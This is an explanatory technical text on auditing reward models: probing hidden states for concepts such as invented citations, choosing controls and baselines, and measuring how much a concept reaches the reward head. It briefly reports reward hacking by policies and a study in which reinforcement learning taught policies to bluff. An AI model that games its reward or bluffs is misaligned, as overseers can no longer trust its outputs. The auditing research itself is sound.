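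However, a probe can fail on a new topic even when the model represents the concept there. Armstrong and colleagues fitted a correctness direction on school science questions and used it to choose answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. In three small models, it beat the models' own answer probabilities by 4.8 to 12.9 percentage points. Directions fitted on TruthfulQA itself beat those probabilities by 38.1 to 44.9 points, so the hidden states contained much more information about correctness on TruthfulQA than the science direction captured. If a probe for invented legal citations fails on medical ones, the auditor should also train a probe on medical citations before concluding anything about them.

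### Why accuracy on the training texts means nothing

With 4,000 training examples, a perfect fit requires v to satisfy 4,000 equations of the form v · hᵢ = yᵢ, where yᵢ is +1 or −1. Because v has 4,096 unknown components, a solution exists for every possible set of labels, including random ones, unless some hidden states are exact linear combinations of others. By a classical result in geometry, even a random labelling of about 8,200 points in this space has a 50% chance of being perfectly separable. The penalty on large weights makes such fits harder to reach, but only testing on new texts can show whether the probe has learned anything.

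Directions that an auditor gets by averaging need the same held-out test. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, extracts directions for six concepts, including confidence, formality and hedging, from each of two reward models. The usual way to get such a direction is to subtract the average hidden state of texts without the concept from the average of texts with it. Two groups of texts almost never have identical averages, so this calculation returns a direction no matter how the texts are labeled.

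### Random labels

A probe that does well on new texts may still have learned most of the task itself, rather than reading the answer from the model's hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a measure of this called selectivity. They trained probes to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had, using the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the tag for each word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

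| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and could memorise almost the whole vocabulary. Selectivity can also change the choice of layer. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first.

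For invented citations, the auditor can give every journal a random label, train a probe on those labels, and test how well it predicts them for new references to the same journals. If it predicts them well, the original probe may be detecting invented references by the journals they tend to name. The random labels should also preserve any pattern the auditor suspects the probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels only among states at the same position, because success rates differed along the text and a probe could do well using position alone. The real probes still beat these controls by 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC on average. If invented references tend to come late in a list, an auditor can likewise shuffle labels only among references at the same list position.

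Low selectivity has more than one explanation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated the control task on a randomly initialised model and found that accuracy fell substantially. Accuracy should not have changed if memorisation depended only on the probe. A probe may therefore memorise well because the hidden states preserve word identity clearly, which is no reason to doubt its result on the real task. The control is most useful as a warning to check for names and phrases that appear in both the training and test data.

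### Baselines that read the text

The auditor should also train a probe on surface cues alone, such as the reference's length, number of authors, year and punctuation, and a classifier on word frequencies to catch cues that nobody listed. If either can pick out the invented references, the contrastive pairs differ in surface cues and need rebuilding. With naturally occurring citations, the probe may also exploit differences in base rates between topics. If 90% of references in legal answers are invented but only 10% in history answers are, a probe that detects only the topic is 90% accurate.

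Several 2026 studies show how much a result can shrink against a stronger baseline. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) is the closest of these to invented citations, since one of its tasks was to detect identifiers that don't exist in a fixed knowledge base. Hidden states alone detected them well. But for the Qwen model, the identifier's identity alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, and adding hidden states to the full set of output-side information raised AUROC by only 0.0016 (0.0040 for Llama). On multiple-choice questions, where the baseline was further from perfect, the gains were 0.029 and 0.060.

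In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe predicted whether a language model was sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics questions. Its AUROC was 0.760, 0.11 higher than that of a word-frequency classifier and 0.16 higher than that of a classifier of the model's written reasoning. A baseline fitted to the model's output uncertainty reached 0.727. On 135 families of questions, the 95% interval for the difference between the probe and this baseline ran from −0.074 to 0.141. That interval includes zero, but the paper would have had a clear positive result if it had used only the two weaker baselines.

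Armstrong and colleagues compared their correctness direction with the model's own answer probabilities as detectors of wrong answers. The direction reached an AUROC of 0.693, against 0.578 for the probabilities. However, the direction used fifty labelled questions and the probabilities used none, so part of the gap may come from the labels. The direction's scores for correct and incorrect answers also overlapped substantially, and Armstrong and colleagues don't consider it a reliable detector on its own.

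*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 points over the best prompt-based baseline, which was within the noise. The paper's explanation is that a model has to encode its decision to refuse somewhere, because it makes that decision, but it need not represent whether an answer is correct, because that depends on the world as well as the answer. Whether a citation is invented also depends on the world, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a reward model represents this just because it represents tone or length.

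Another problem is that a probe on hidden states may do no better than a strong model that reads only the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicted from the first 48 tokens of an answer whether its conclusion would be correct. Where those tokens did not yet state the answer, hidden states gave an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for simple features of the token probabilities. But across questions, the hidden states did not beat a fine-tuned language model that read the visible text. Similarly, *Masked by Consensus*, by Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, found that on standard tests, probes on a model's own hidden states predicted the correctness of its answers no better than probes on another model's.

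These comparisons test whether a model contains information that an outside reader lacks. An auditor only has to rule out that the probe relies on cues that were easy to read before the reward model processed the text. Fair baselines, such as surface counts and word frequencies, are about as simple as the probe and take the text itself as input. A strong text classifier, such as a fine-tuned language model, is still worth training because it may expose a flaw in the pairs. If it matches the probe, though, this doesn't show that the reward model lacks the concept. The classifier may have learned in pretraining which papers exist, and the reward model may have learned the same thing.

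A probe that passes all of this shows only that the concept is readable, not that the reward model uses it.

### What a failed probe leaves open

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tried to use a language model's hidden states to identify the path the model had not chosen in a small rule-based world. The planned probe had an accuracy of 0.020 on 293 pairs of worlds, while a baseline given the text and the observed choice reached 0.195. The baseline's success means the input contained the information, so the probe's failure may be due more to the probe than to the model. Sion redesigned the test and used positive controls to confirm that the method could detect known signals. Accuracy was then 0.521, not significantly above the chance level of 0.5. Sion still did not conclude that the model lacked this representation, since the result covers only the probes and positions tested.

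When a probe for invented references fails, the auditor must rule out several explanations. The wrong layer and the wrong position are the easiest to rule out, because trying others takes little effort. Checking for too little data is also easy: the auditor trains the probe on 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples and plots its accuracy on the test set. If the curve is still rising at 4,000, the auditor cannot yet tell from the probe what the hidden states contain.

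A nonlinear encoding is harder to rule out. Suppose that one direction in the hidden state records whether the named author is a biologist (a = +1) or a physicist (a = −1), and another records whether the title is about biology (b = +1) or physics (b = −1). A mismatch between author and title (ab = −1) suggests an invented reference. If all four combinations are equally common, every linear score vₐ·a + v_b·b has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for mismatches, but a probe with one hidden layer can detect them easily.

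The remedy is to repeat the test with a small nonlinear probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this for small networks trained on formal tasks such as tracking the depth of nested brackets. Where a linear probe had scored only 0.560 and 0.572, the nonlinear probe scored 0.525 and 0.517, so the linear probe had not failed because it was linear. A nonlinear probe can also miss a concept that the model represents. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment by Nadaf covering 72 combinations of task and model. In five of them, three decoding methods, including a two-layer probe, could not read the answer from the hidden states, yet adding a vector to those states steered the model's output.

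Before reporting a failure, the auditor should also run a positive control on the same texts and positions, with the same number of examples. For instance, the probe might predict whether the reference's year is before 2000 or whether its author appears earlier in the answer. If the probe can't detect these properties, its failure to detect invented references is little evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept. Success on a very easy control is also little evidence that the probe could detect a subtler concept, so at least one control should be about as subtle as the concept being tested.

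### Information in principle and information that a reader can use

Even with unlimited data and every possible probe, the question of whether a hidden state contains a concept has an awkward answer. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, defined the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a label T and a hidden state R:

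I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left once R is known. A model calculates its hidden states from the text, so they can't contain more information about the label than the text does. If different texts always give different hidden states, the states contain just as much, because someone with unlimited computing power could recover the text from them. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different texts do give different states. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves this for transformer language models under certain conditions, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports that GPT-2 meets them.

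When a text names a paper, the model's hidden state determines the name, and someone with a complete library catalogue could use it to check whether the paper exists. It would be strange to say that the model therefore represents whether the paper exists. If being able to work out a concept from the hidden state and outside information were enough, almost every concept would count as represented.

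Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a more helpful measure. They first fix a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. The usable information in X about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach when it sees X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest it can reach without seeing X. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. Their example is an encrypted message. The encrypted and the decrypted text carry the same mutual information about the sender's plans, but a reader without the means to break the cipher can use only the decrypted one. Decryption therefore creates usable information, although it creates no mutual information. The layers of a reward model can do likewise, turning a fact that was buried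 in the text into one that a linear probe can read.

Suppose half the references are invented, so the uncertainty is one bit. On new texts, a word-frequency baseline has a loss of 0.90 bits and a linear probe on the hidden states has a loss of 0.55. The usable information is then at least 0.10 bits for the baseline and about 0.45 for the probe. The difference of 0.35 bits is the information that the model's processing has made easier to read. Pimentel and colleagues estimated the same kind of gain for BERT, a 2018 language model, over word embeddings that ignore context. The gain for parts of speech was positive in only five of eleven languages, and the gain for grammatical relations was at most 12%. Both tasks had seemed to show rich representations when researchers looked only at accuracy.

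The formulas also show why a probe's success is stronger evidence than its failure. Apart from sampling error, a probe's loss on new data can only overestimate H(T | R), so a good probe puts a lower bound on the information present, while a bad one gives only the trivial bound of zero. An auditor can learn more from failure by fixing the family V of probes. For suitably restricted families, Xu, Zhao and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate shrinks roughly with 1/√n, so four times as many examples halve it. With enough data, the auditor can then show that no linear probe of limited weight extracts more than, say, 0.02 bits at a given layer and position, although other kinds of probe might.

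Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Hewitt and Liang prefer probes that cannot memorise much. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the best-performing probe of any size, since it gives the tightest estimate of how much information the representation holds. In an audit, the choice depends on the verdict the auditor wants to support. To call a concept disregarded, the auditor has to show that the reward model represents it, and a simple probe is the more cautious choice because it is less able to learn the concept itself. To call a concept absent, the auditor should show that the strongest probe the data can support fails to find it.

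The reward head is linear, so a linear probe at the last token of the final layer has the same form as the head. If such a probe can recover the author's field and the title's field but not their mismatch, as in the example above, no choice of head weights can penalise mismatches on average. At earlier layers, a nonlinear probe is appropriate because the remaining layers could still compute the mismatch.

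### Lost in reward training or never learned

If the probe fails on the reward model, the auditor can repeat it on the language model the developer started from, using the same texts, positions and splits.

| Readable in the starting model? | Readable in the reward model? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Reward training kept the concept |
| Yes | No | Reward training removed the concept or made it harder to read |
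| No | Yes | The concept became readable during reward training |
| No | No | Neither model learned it, as far as these probes can tell |

In the second row, the developer should change the reward training, because the starting model had the concept and the reward model lost it. In the last row, the developer needs a starting model that knows more, or a tool that looks up references. If the starting model was a post-trained assistant, the auditor should also test the pretrained model, because post-training may have removed the concept before reward training began.

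The comparison also prevents a mistaken conclusion when a probe succeeds. In *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), before reinforcement learning started, a probe read the hidden state of a small game from a language model with an accuracy of 0.87, where chance was 0.14. High accuracy after training would therefore have been little evidence of what the model learned from training.

The auditor should train a new probe on the reward model as well as transferring the old one. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) did both for policies that reinforcement learning had taught to bluff. The concept was whether the answer to a question could be derived from the information given, and a positive probe score meant that it could. In ten runs where honesty collapsed, the old probe gave underivable questions an average score between +2 and +13, so its original cutoff no longer worked. But derivable questions scored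 +22 to +27, and the probe still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. An auditor who looked only at the old probe's accuracy at that cutoff might have concluded that training had erased the concept.

How much can change depends on how far training moved the hidden states. If the language model is frozen, as in *OR Else*, the hidden states can't lose anything, so the comparison is pointless. In a preliminary run for *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), reinforcement learning barely changed some models. Their hidden states had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the originals, and the old probe's AUC moved by at most 0.002. For models trained by distillation, the similarities were 0.79 to 0.96. A probe that still works on the reward model means little if the hidden states barely moved, so this similarity is worth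 measuring first.

Models may rarely lose a concept outright. *When Does Reward Teach State?* looked for training runs that erased the readable game state and found none, even in two runs where the policy ended up playing worse than random. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether an image contained a certain object. Linear probes on the residual stream could read nearly everything else about the scene, such as the colours of background objects, with almost perfect accuracy. The two output values for "yes" and "no" mostly contained information that affected the answer, such as whether noise had corrupted the image. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that residual connections tend to preserve information from layer to layer, and that a general-purpose model must be able to answer questions it has not yet received.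 None of these experiments used reward models, which also have residual connections but don't need to answer further questions. A reasonable prediction is that reward models, too, represent many concepts that don't affect their output.

### A reward model designed to discard what preferences don't depend on

Some developers want the irrelevant information gone. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose InfoRM, a reward model with an information bottleneck. It compresses the input into a latent representation and computes the score from that. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) writes the general bottleneck objective as

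minimise I(x; h) − λ · I(h; y)

For a reward model, x is the input text, h the latent representation and y the preference label. Keeping a concept in h raises the first term. The second term can offset this increase if the concept helps to predict preferences. Otherwise, training removes the concept from h. Both terms are hard to compute, so Miao and colleagues optimise a variational approximation. Methods of this kind normally add random noise to h, which can destroy information that an ordinary deterministic layer would often preserve.

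InfoRM should turn disregarded concepts into absent ones, at least in the latent representation. Miao and colleagues designed it to stop reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model, and they hope it filters out spurious cues such as length. But the objective removes only information that doesn't help predict the labels. If raters preferred longer answers, length predicts their choices, so the objective favors keeping it. If the raters never opened the references, whether a reference exists predicts almost nothing, so the objective favors discarding that concept, even though it may be the one a developer would most like to recover.

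Nobody appears to have used probes to test which concepts InfoRM's bottleneck removes. Miao and colleagues report that across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model showed up as outliers in InfoRM's latent space. This helps detect reward hacking, but it doesn't show which concepts the compression removed. A direct test would train an ordinary reward model and InfoRM on the same preference pairs and probe both for a concept that raters ignored. The auditor would probe InfoRM just before the bottleneck and in the latent representation. If the design works as intended, the concept should be readable in the ordinary model and before InfoRM's bottleneck, but even a strong nonlinear probe should fail to find it in the latent representation.

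## Calculating how much of a concept reaches the reward head

When a probe can detect a concept but editing the text to change that concept doesn't change the score, the auditor needs to find where in the model the concept is lost. Arithmetic on the model's weights can partly answer this, because the last step of a standard reward model is simple.

### Directions with no direct effect

The score is r = w · h + b. If an edit moves the final hidden state by Δh, the score changes by

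Δr = w · Δh = ‖w‖ ‖Δh‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Δh. A change at right angles to w leaves the score alone, however large it is. With 4,096 dimensions there are 4,095 independent directions of this kind.

If a reward head has weights w = (1, 0.5, 0), adding (0, 0, 1) to the hidden state doesn't change the score because the third weight is zero. Adding (1, −2, 0) doesn't change it either, but only because 1 × 1 and 0.5 × (−2) cancel. Suppose the first number tracks how well sourced an answer looks and the second tracks how believable its references are. An invented reference that raises the first by one and lowers the second by two has no effect on the score. In another answer, it might still raise the first by one but lower the second by three, and the score would drop by half a point.

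A concept's direction has no effect on the score only if it is at exactly 90 degrees to the reward head's weight vector. Most directions are slightly off, so most concepts have some effect.

For a text edit taken as a whole, w · Δh is the score change that the auditor has already measured. The algebra helps when it splits that change into parts. If v is a unit vector for the concept's direction, then

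Δr = (w · v)(v · Δh) + w · (the rest of Δh)

The first term is the concept's contribution to the score change, and the second is the contribution of everything else the edit changed. The two can cancel, so a total of zero might be −0.4 plus 0.4. The auditor should estimate v on other texts, such as naturally occurring invented citations, because if v is the average Δh of the same edits, the first term only repeats the average score change.

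A probe's weights are a poor choice for v because they show how to read a concept from the hidden state, not how the state changes with the concept. Let h = (c + n, n), where c is the concept and n is unrelated noise. The best probe has weights (1, −1), which cancel the noise and leave c, but changing the concept moves the state along (1, 0). If the reward head's weights are w = (1, 1), using the probe's weights as v gives w · v = 0, which suggests the concept has no effect, even though each unit of it adds one point to the score.

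### Splitting the score by layer

The residual stream at the last token is a running sum, so the score splits too. Each layer adds an attention output, a_ℓ, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP output, m_ℓ, which processes the token on its own. If e is the initial embedding,

r = w · e + Σ (w · a_ℓ + w · m_ℓ) + b

A model with 32 layers has 65 terms besides b. The *reward-lens* library calculates them for both responses in a pair and subtracts one set from the other. In one helpfulness pair scored by Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the last three MLPs contributed 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points to the gap. If all the terms for a contrastive pair are near zero, no layer writes the concept along w. Large terms with opposite signs cancel, and the auditor should look for contexts where they stop cancelling.

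These terms cover only the direct route from a layer to the head. A layer's output also feeds later layers, and computation at the citation's own tokens has no direct term. Partial sums, which project the hidden state at some layer onto w, have the same limit. On the Skywork model, they reached half of the final gap only about 90% of the way through the layers. In Armstrong and colleagues' language models, correctness was easiest to read well before that depth, so a concept could be readable in an earlier layer, have no projection on w there, and still affect the score later. In the two reward models that *reward-lens* covers, the size of a component's term did not predict the effect of replacing its output.

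### The normalisation step

Most reward models rescale the residual stream just before the head. Under root-mean-square normalisation, the score is

r = w · (h / s) + b, where s = √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d)

Here h is the residual stream before rescaling, and d is its number of dimensions. The rescaling step also multiplies each entry by a learned gain, which the auditor can fold into w. The linear algebra is exact for the rescaled state h / s but can fail for h.

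Let w = (1, 0, 0), h = (3, 4, 0) and b = 0. Then s = √(25/3) = 2.89 and the score is 3/2.89 = 1.04. Adding (0, 0, 5) to h raises s to √(50/3) = 4.08 and lowers the score to 0.73, even though (0, 0, 5) is at right angles to w. The head gives the third number no weight, but that number increases s, and dividing by a larger s shrinks the other numbers.

In general, adding a vector v at right angles to both w and h multiplies the score, excluding b, by 1/√(1 + ‖v‖²/‖h‖²). This is a loss of 0.5% if v is a tenth as long as h, and 29% if they are the same length. The rescaling pulls scores towards b, lowering those above it and raising those below it, so the average change over a mixed set of answers may be close to zero. It can also change which response scores higher, since each response has its own s. With b = 0, a response at 2.0 that loses 29% drops to 1.41, below another response at 1.8.

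Language models do affect their outputs through the normalisation scale. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small whose output lies almost entirely in directions that barely affect the token scores. They set each neuron to its average value, once with the normalisation scale recalculated and once with it frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, freezing the scale made no significant difference. For the six neurons of interest, it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found a pair of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B that works in a similar way, although other features in the same region had a negligible effect on the model's confidence.

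GPT-2 Small has only about a dozen such directions out of 768, because its output layer has to score some 50,000 tokens. A reward model has thousands, because its head has a single weight vector. Neither study tested reward models, so it is unclear whether they use the scale this way, but an auditor can easily check by calculating the effect of a change with s recalculated and again with s frozen. The difference is the part of the effect that comes through the scale. *reward-lens* leaves the normalisation out when it projects states onto w. Its author found that this made little difference to the depth at which preferences form, but an auditor who wants to show that an effect is below 0.1 points needs to include it.

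### What counts as a small cosine

Papers often report the cosine between a concept's direction and w. To interpret it, readers need to know what cosine to expect from a concept unrelated to the score. In d dimensions, the cosine between w and a random direction has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. For d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, so 95% of random directions have a cosine within 0.031 of zero.

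By this standard, every concept in *reward-lens* is aligned with the score. On the Skywork model, the cosines of six concepts ran from 0.245 to 0.340, all at least 15 standard deviations from zero. On ArmoRM, a reward model with several objectives, they ran from −0.052 to 0.080, and even the one closest to zero was about three standard deviations away. But the Skywork cosines were 0.261 for confidence and 0.245 for hedging, and a model that rewarded confidence should penalise hedging. The more likely explanation is that the six directions share a component, such as a general difference between the kinds of text in the example pairs, and that w is aligned with this component.

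Random directions are a bad baseline because they treat all dimensions alike, while real hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others. Suppose an auditor labels texts at random and subtracts one group's average hidden state from the other's. The cosine of the result with w has a standard deviation of roughly

√(variance of the hidden states along w / their total variance)

If the variance were spread evenly, the ratio would be 1/4,096 and the standard deviation would again be 0.016. If 1% of the variance lies along w, the standard deviation is 0.1, and a cosine of 0.15 is unremarkable. There is some reason to expect this, because training builds w from differences between hidden states, and those differences are largest in the directions where the states vary most. The baseline can also be narrower than 0.016 when a few directions account for much of the hidden state's length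 but have almost no direct effect on the output, as in the language models that Sun and colleagues discuss.

The auditor should therefore compute the baseline from the contrastive pairs. This involves flipping the sign of each pair's Δh with probability one half, averaging the results, and taking the cosine with w. Repeating this a thousand times shows how large the cosine tends to be for such pairs when the labels are random. Placebo edits give a second baseline that includes the side effects of editing.

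Selecting pairs by their scores biases the comparison. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) measured cosines in eight reward models, using matched pairs of a good response and a flawed one. Some of the flawed responses relied on fake authority. Across all training pairs, the direction from good to flawed had an average cosine of −0.05 with w. Across only the pairs in which the model had preferred the flawed response, the average was +0.24. That second cosine was guaranteed to be positive, because selection made w · Δh positive in every one of those pairs. The selected pairs may still better isolate what the model rewards, as *HARVE* concludes. A cosine of zero does not rule out a problem either. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-8B had a cosine of 0.00 on all pairs, averaged over the categories under study, yet it preferred the flawed response in about 42% of test pairs from those categories.

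### Alignment times variation

How much a concept moves the score depends on how much the concept varies as well as on its cosine, so you can't measure the effect from the cosine alone, even with a good baseline. The two concepts below are invented examples for a model with ‖w‖ = 1.

| Concept | Cosine with w | Typical change in hidden state | Typical change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
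| B | 0.02 | 20 | 0.40 |

Concept B's cosine is well within the range for random directions, but B moves the score nearly three times as much as A. If the auditor's margin is 0.2 points, only A counts as disregarded.

Adding a fixed amount of a concept to the hidden state doesn't get around this. *reward-lens* added multiples of each concept's vector and measured the slope, which is the change in score per unit added. On the Skywork model, the slopes were between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine for all six concepts. The linear formula predicts this for vectors of equal length, so the slopes add almost no information to the cosines. To get a figure in score units that can be compared with the margin, the auditor has to multiply the slope by how far real texts move along the direction.

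### Gradients at earlier layers

The head's weights apply only to the end of the network. For a hidden state a at an earlier layer, or at the citation's own tokens, the score is some curved function F(a). Its gradient ∇F(a) does the job of w for small changes:

F(a + δ) ≈ F(a) + ∇F(a) · δ

One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every layer and token.

Attribution patching applies this formula to a pair of texts. It sets δ to the difference between a component's activations on the two texts and multiplies it by the gradient. This estimates the effects of all components from two forward passes and one backward pass. The exact method, activation patching, replaces one component's activation with its value on the other text and reruns the rest of the model. That takes one run per component, and *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations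 for a 1,024-token prompt in a 70-billion-parameter model. For an audit, the two texts could be an answer with a real reference and the same answer with an invented one. The two references should have the same number of tokens so that the text after them stays aligned.

The gradient is misleading wherever the score has flattened out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although reducing x to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. A reward model might likewise apply its whole penalty at the first invented reference. The gradient would then be zero for an answer with three invented references, and the concept would seem to have no effect on the score.

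Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dt

They estimate that the method takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second, so the average gradient is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the change in F. For an auditor with contrastive pairs, the version with the real reference is a natural baseline, and the attributions then add up to the score change from the edit.

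Completeness also creates false zeros. Suppose the score rises by a point with the first hedge in an answer and falls by a point with the second. An answer with two hedges then scores the same as one with none, so the attribution to hedging is zero. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version for methods that, like integrated gradients, are complete and treat separate additive terms separately. For model classes about as flexible as neural networks, such a method can return zero whether or not the output is sensitive to the feature. Linear models are an exception, so this problem doesn't arise at the reward head. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many changed inputs instead.

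| Case | Actual change | Gradient at the start × change | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat region: x from 2 to 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Normalisation example: adding (0, 0, 5) | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| One hedge helps, a second hurts: x from 2 to 0 | 0, but +1 halfway | +2 | 0 |

With several features, whether a feature gets zero credit can also depend on the path taken from the baseline to the input. For F = min(x₁, x₂), a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients credit the whole change to x₁ and none to x₂. Shapley values, which average over the orders in which features can change, give each of them half. If x₁ is how much evidence an answer offers and x₂ is how reliable that evidence is, integrated gradients give reliability no credit, although the score would fall to zero without it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof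 singling out integrated gradients as the right method assumes the straight path.

### When attribution patching misses an effect

Most users of attribution patching want the components with the largest effects, and they can remove false positives by measuring the effects at the top of the list exactly. An auditor looking for concepts that don't affect the score needs the bottom of the list, where missed effects end up. Kramár and colleagues identify two causes of missed effects. First, attention weights near 0 or 1 have almost no gradient, like the flat region above. Second, a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers can nearly cancel. If these are +1.00 and −0.90, the true total is 0.10, but a 10% error in the second turns it into −0.99 and shrinks the estimate to 0.01.

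The method fixes the first problem by recalculating the attention weights exactly before applying the gradient. For the second, it blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the estimates, so that opposing effects no longer cancel. It also replaces random groups of the remaining components, which gives a statistical bound on the effects still missed. Auditors need this bound most, although effects within a group can also cancel.

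Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors on 14 combinations of language model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect and 27th by the estimate, which was too small by a factor of 4.4. Most of the error comes from the curvature of the rest of the network:

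error ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F. This term costs about one more backward pass. They divide it by the estimate to flag unreliable results, but a disregarded concept has an estimate near zero, which makes the ratio useless. For such cases they advise looking at the absolute error, and an auditor can compare that directly with the margin. In the normalisation example, the gradient estimate is 0 and the curvature term is −0.52. The true change is −0.30, so the correction overshoots, but it does reveal an effect that the gradient missed entirely. Splitting the change into several smaller steps brings the result closer.

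The estimates can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, a 2023 paper, found that the estimates were about twice the exact effects and only weakly correlated with them (R² = 0.27).

Averaging over more pairs won't necessarily help, because a component's error tends to recur across prompts of the same task, as Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. An equivalence test on 2,000 estimates could therefore produce a narrow interval around the wrong value. Because the errors recur, they can also be corrected. Zhang, Zheng and Wang measured a few prompts exactly and corrected the rest by the average error, which cut the error in average effects on a factual-recall task by 75% to 79%. An auditor can do the same with a few dozen exact replacements, and should also use exact replacements for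 the final test of any "no effect" finding.

### Models without a single weight vector

ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced, has 19 linear heads for objectives such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A gating network reads the prompt and gives each objective a weight gₖ(x). The weights are non-negative and sum to one. Because most objectives correlated with verbosity, the designers also subtract a multiple λₖ of the verbosity score from each. Apart from constants, the score is w(x) · h, with

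w(x) = Σ gₖ(x) (wₖ − λₖ w_verbosity)

The gate uses only the prompt, so two responses to the same prompt share the same w(x) and the algebra holds for each prompt separately. A safety concept can have a large effect on the score for a dangerous request and almost none on the score for a maths problem. To rule out a direct effect on every prompt, the auditor can calculate (wₖ − λₖ w_verbosity) · Δh for all 19 objectives. The score change is a weighted average of these values, so it can't exceed the largest of them in size. At least 4,077 independent directions have no direct effect on the score for any prompt.

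By default, *reward-lens* uses the plain average of ArmoRM's 19 heads as w, a choice its documentation describes as an approximation. This gives the safety head a weight of one nineteenth even on prompts where the gate gives it a large weight. The low cosines on ArmoRM may partly result from this choice, so they are weak evidence that those concepts don't affect the score.

Gate weights alone are not enough, because they show which prompts a head handles but not how it scores the responses. In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained a gated model with 20 linear heads and measured each head's contribution to a pair as its gate weight times its score difference. On the pairs where a head's contribution was largest, its ranking of the two responses matched the full model's 93% of the time, compared with 78% on the pairs where its gate weight was largest. But removing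 the head changed the model's choice in only about 8% of either set. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* avoids gates by averaging five scores, so each contributes a fifth of its value on every prompt.

Some reward heads aren't linear. The reward model in *IntelliAsk* (2026), for example, passes the hidden states of the last 50 output tokens through a small transformer for each objective. A model like this has no w, so the auditor has to use gradients and exact replacements all the way to the output.

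Judges that generate text have no reward head, but a judge that answers "A" or "B" has something close to one. A language model scores each possible next token with its own weight vector u, so the judge's leaning towards A is

(u_A − u_B) · (h / s)

and u_A − u_B takes the place of w. The scale s multiplies the whole expression. It can therefore make the verdict more or less confident, but it can't reverse it, as it can when a reward model scores two responses separately. If the judge gives a rating from 1 to 10, the auditor can take the gradient of the expected rating, which weights each number by its probability.

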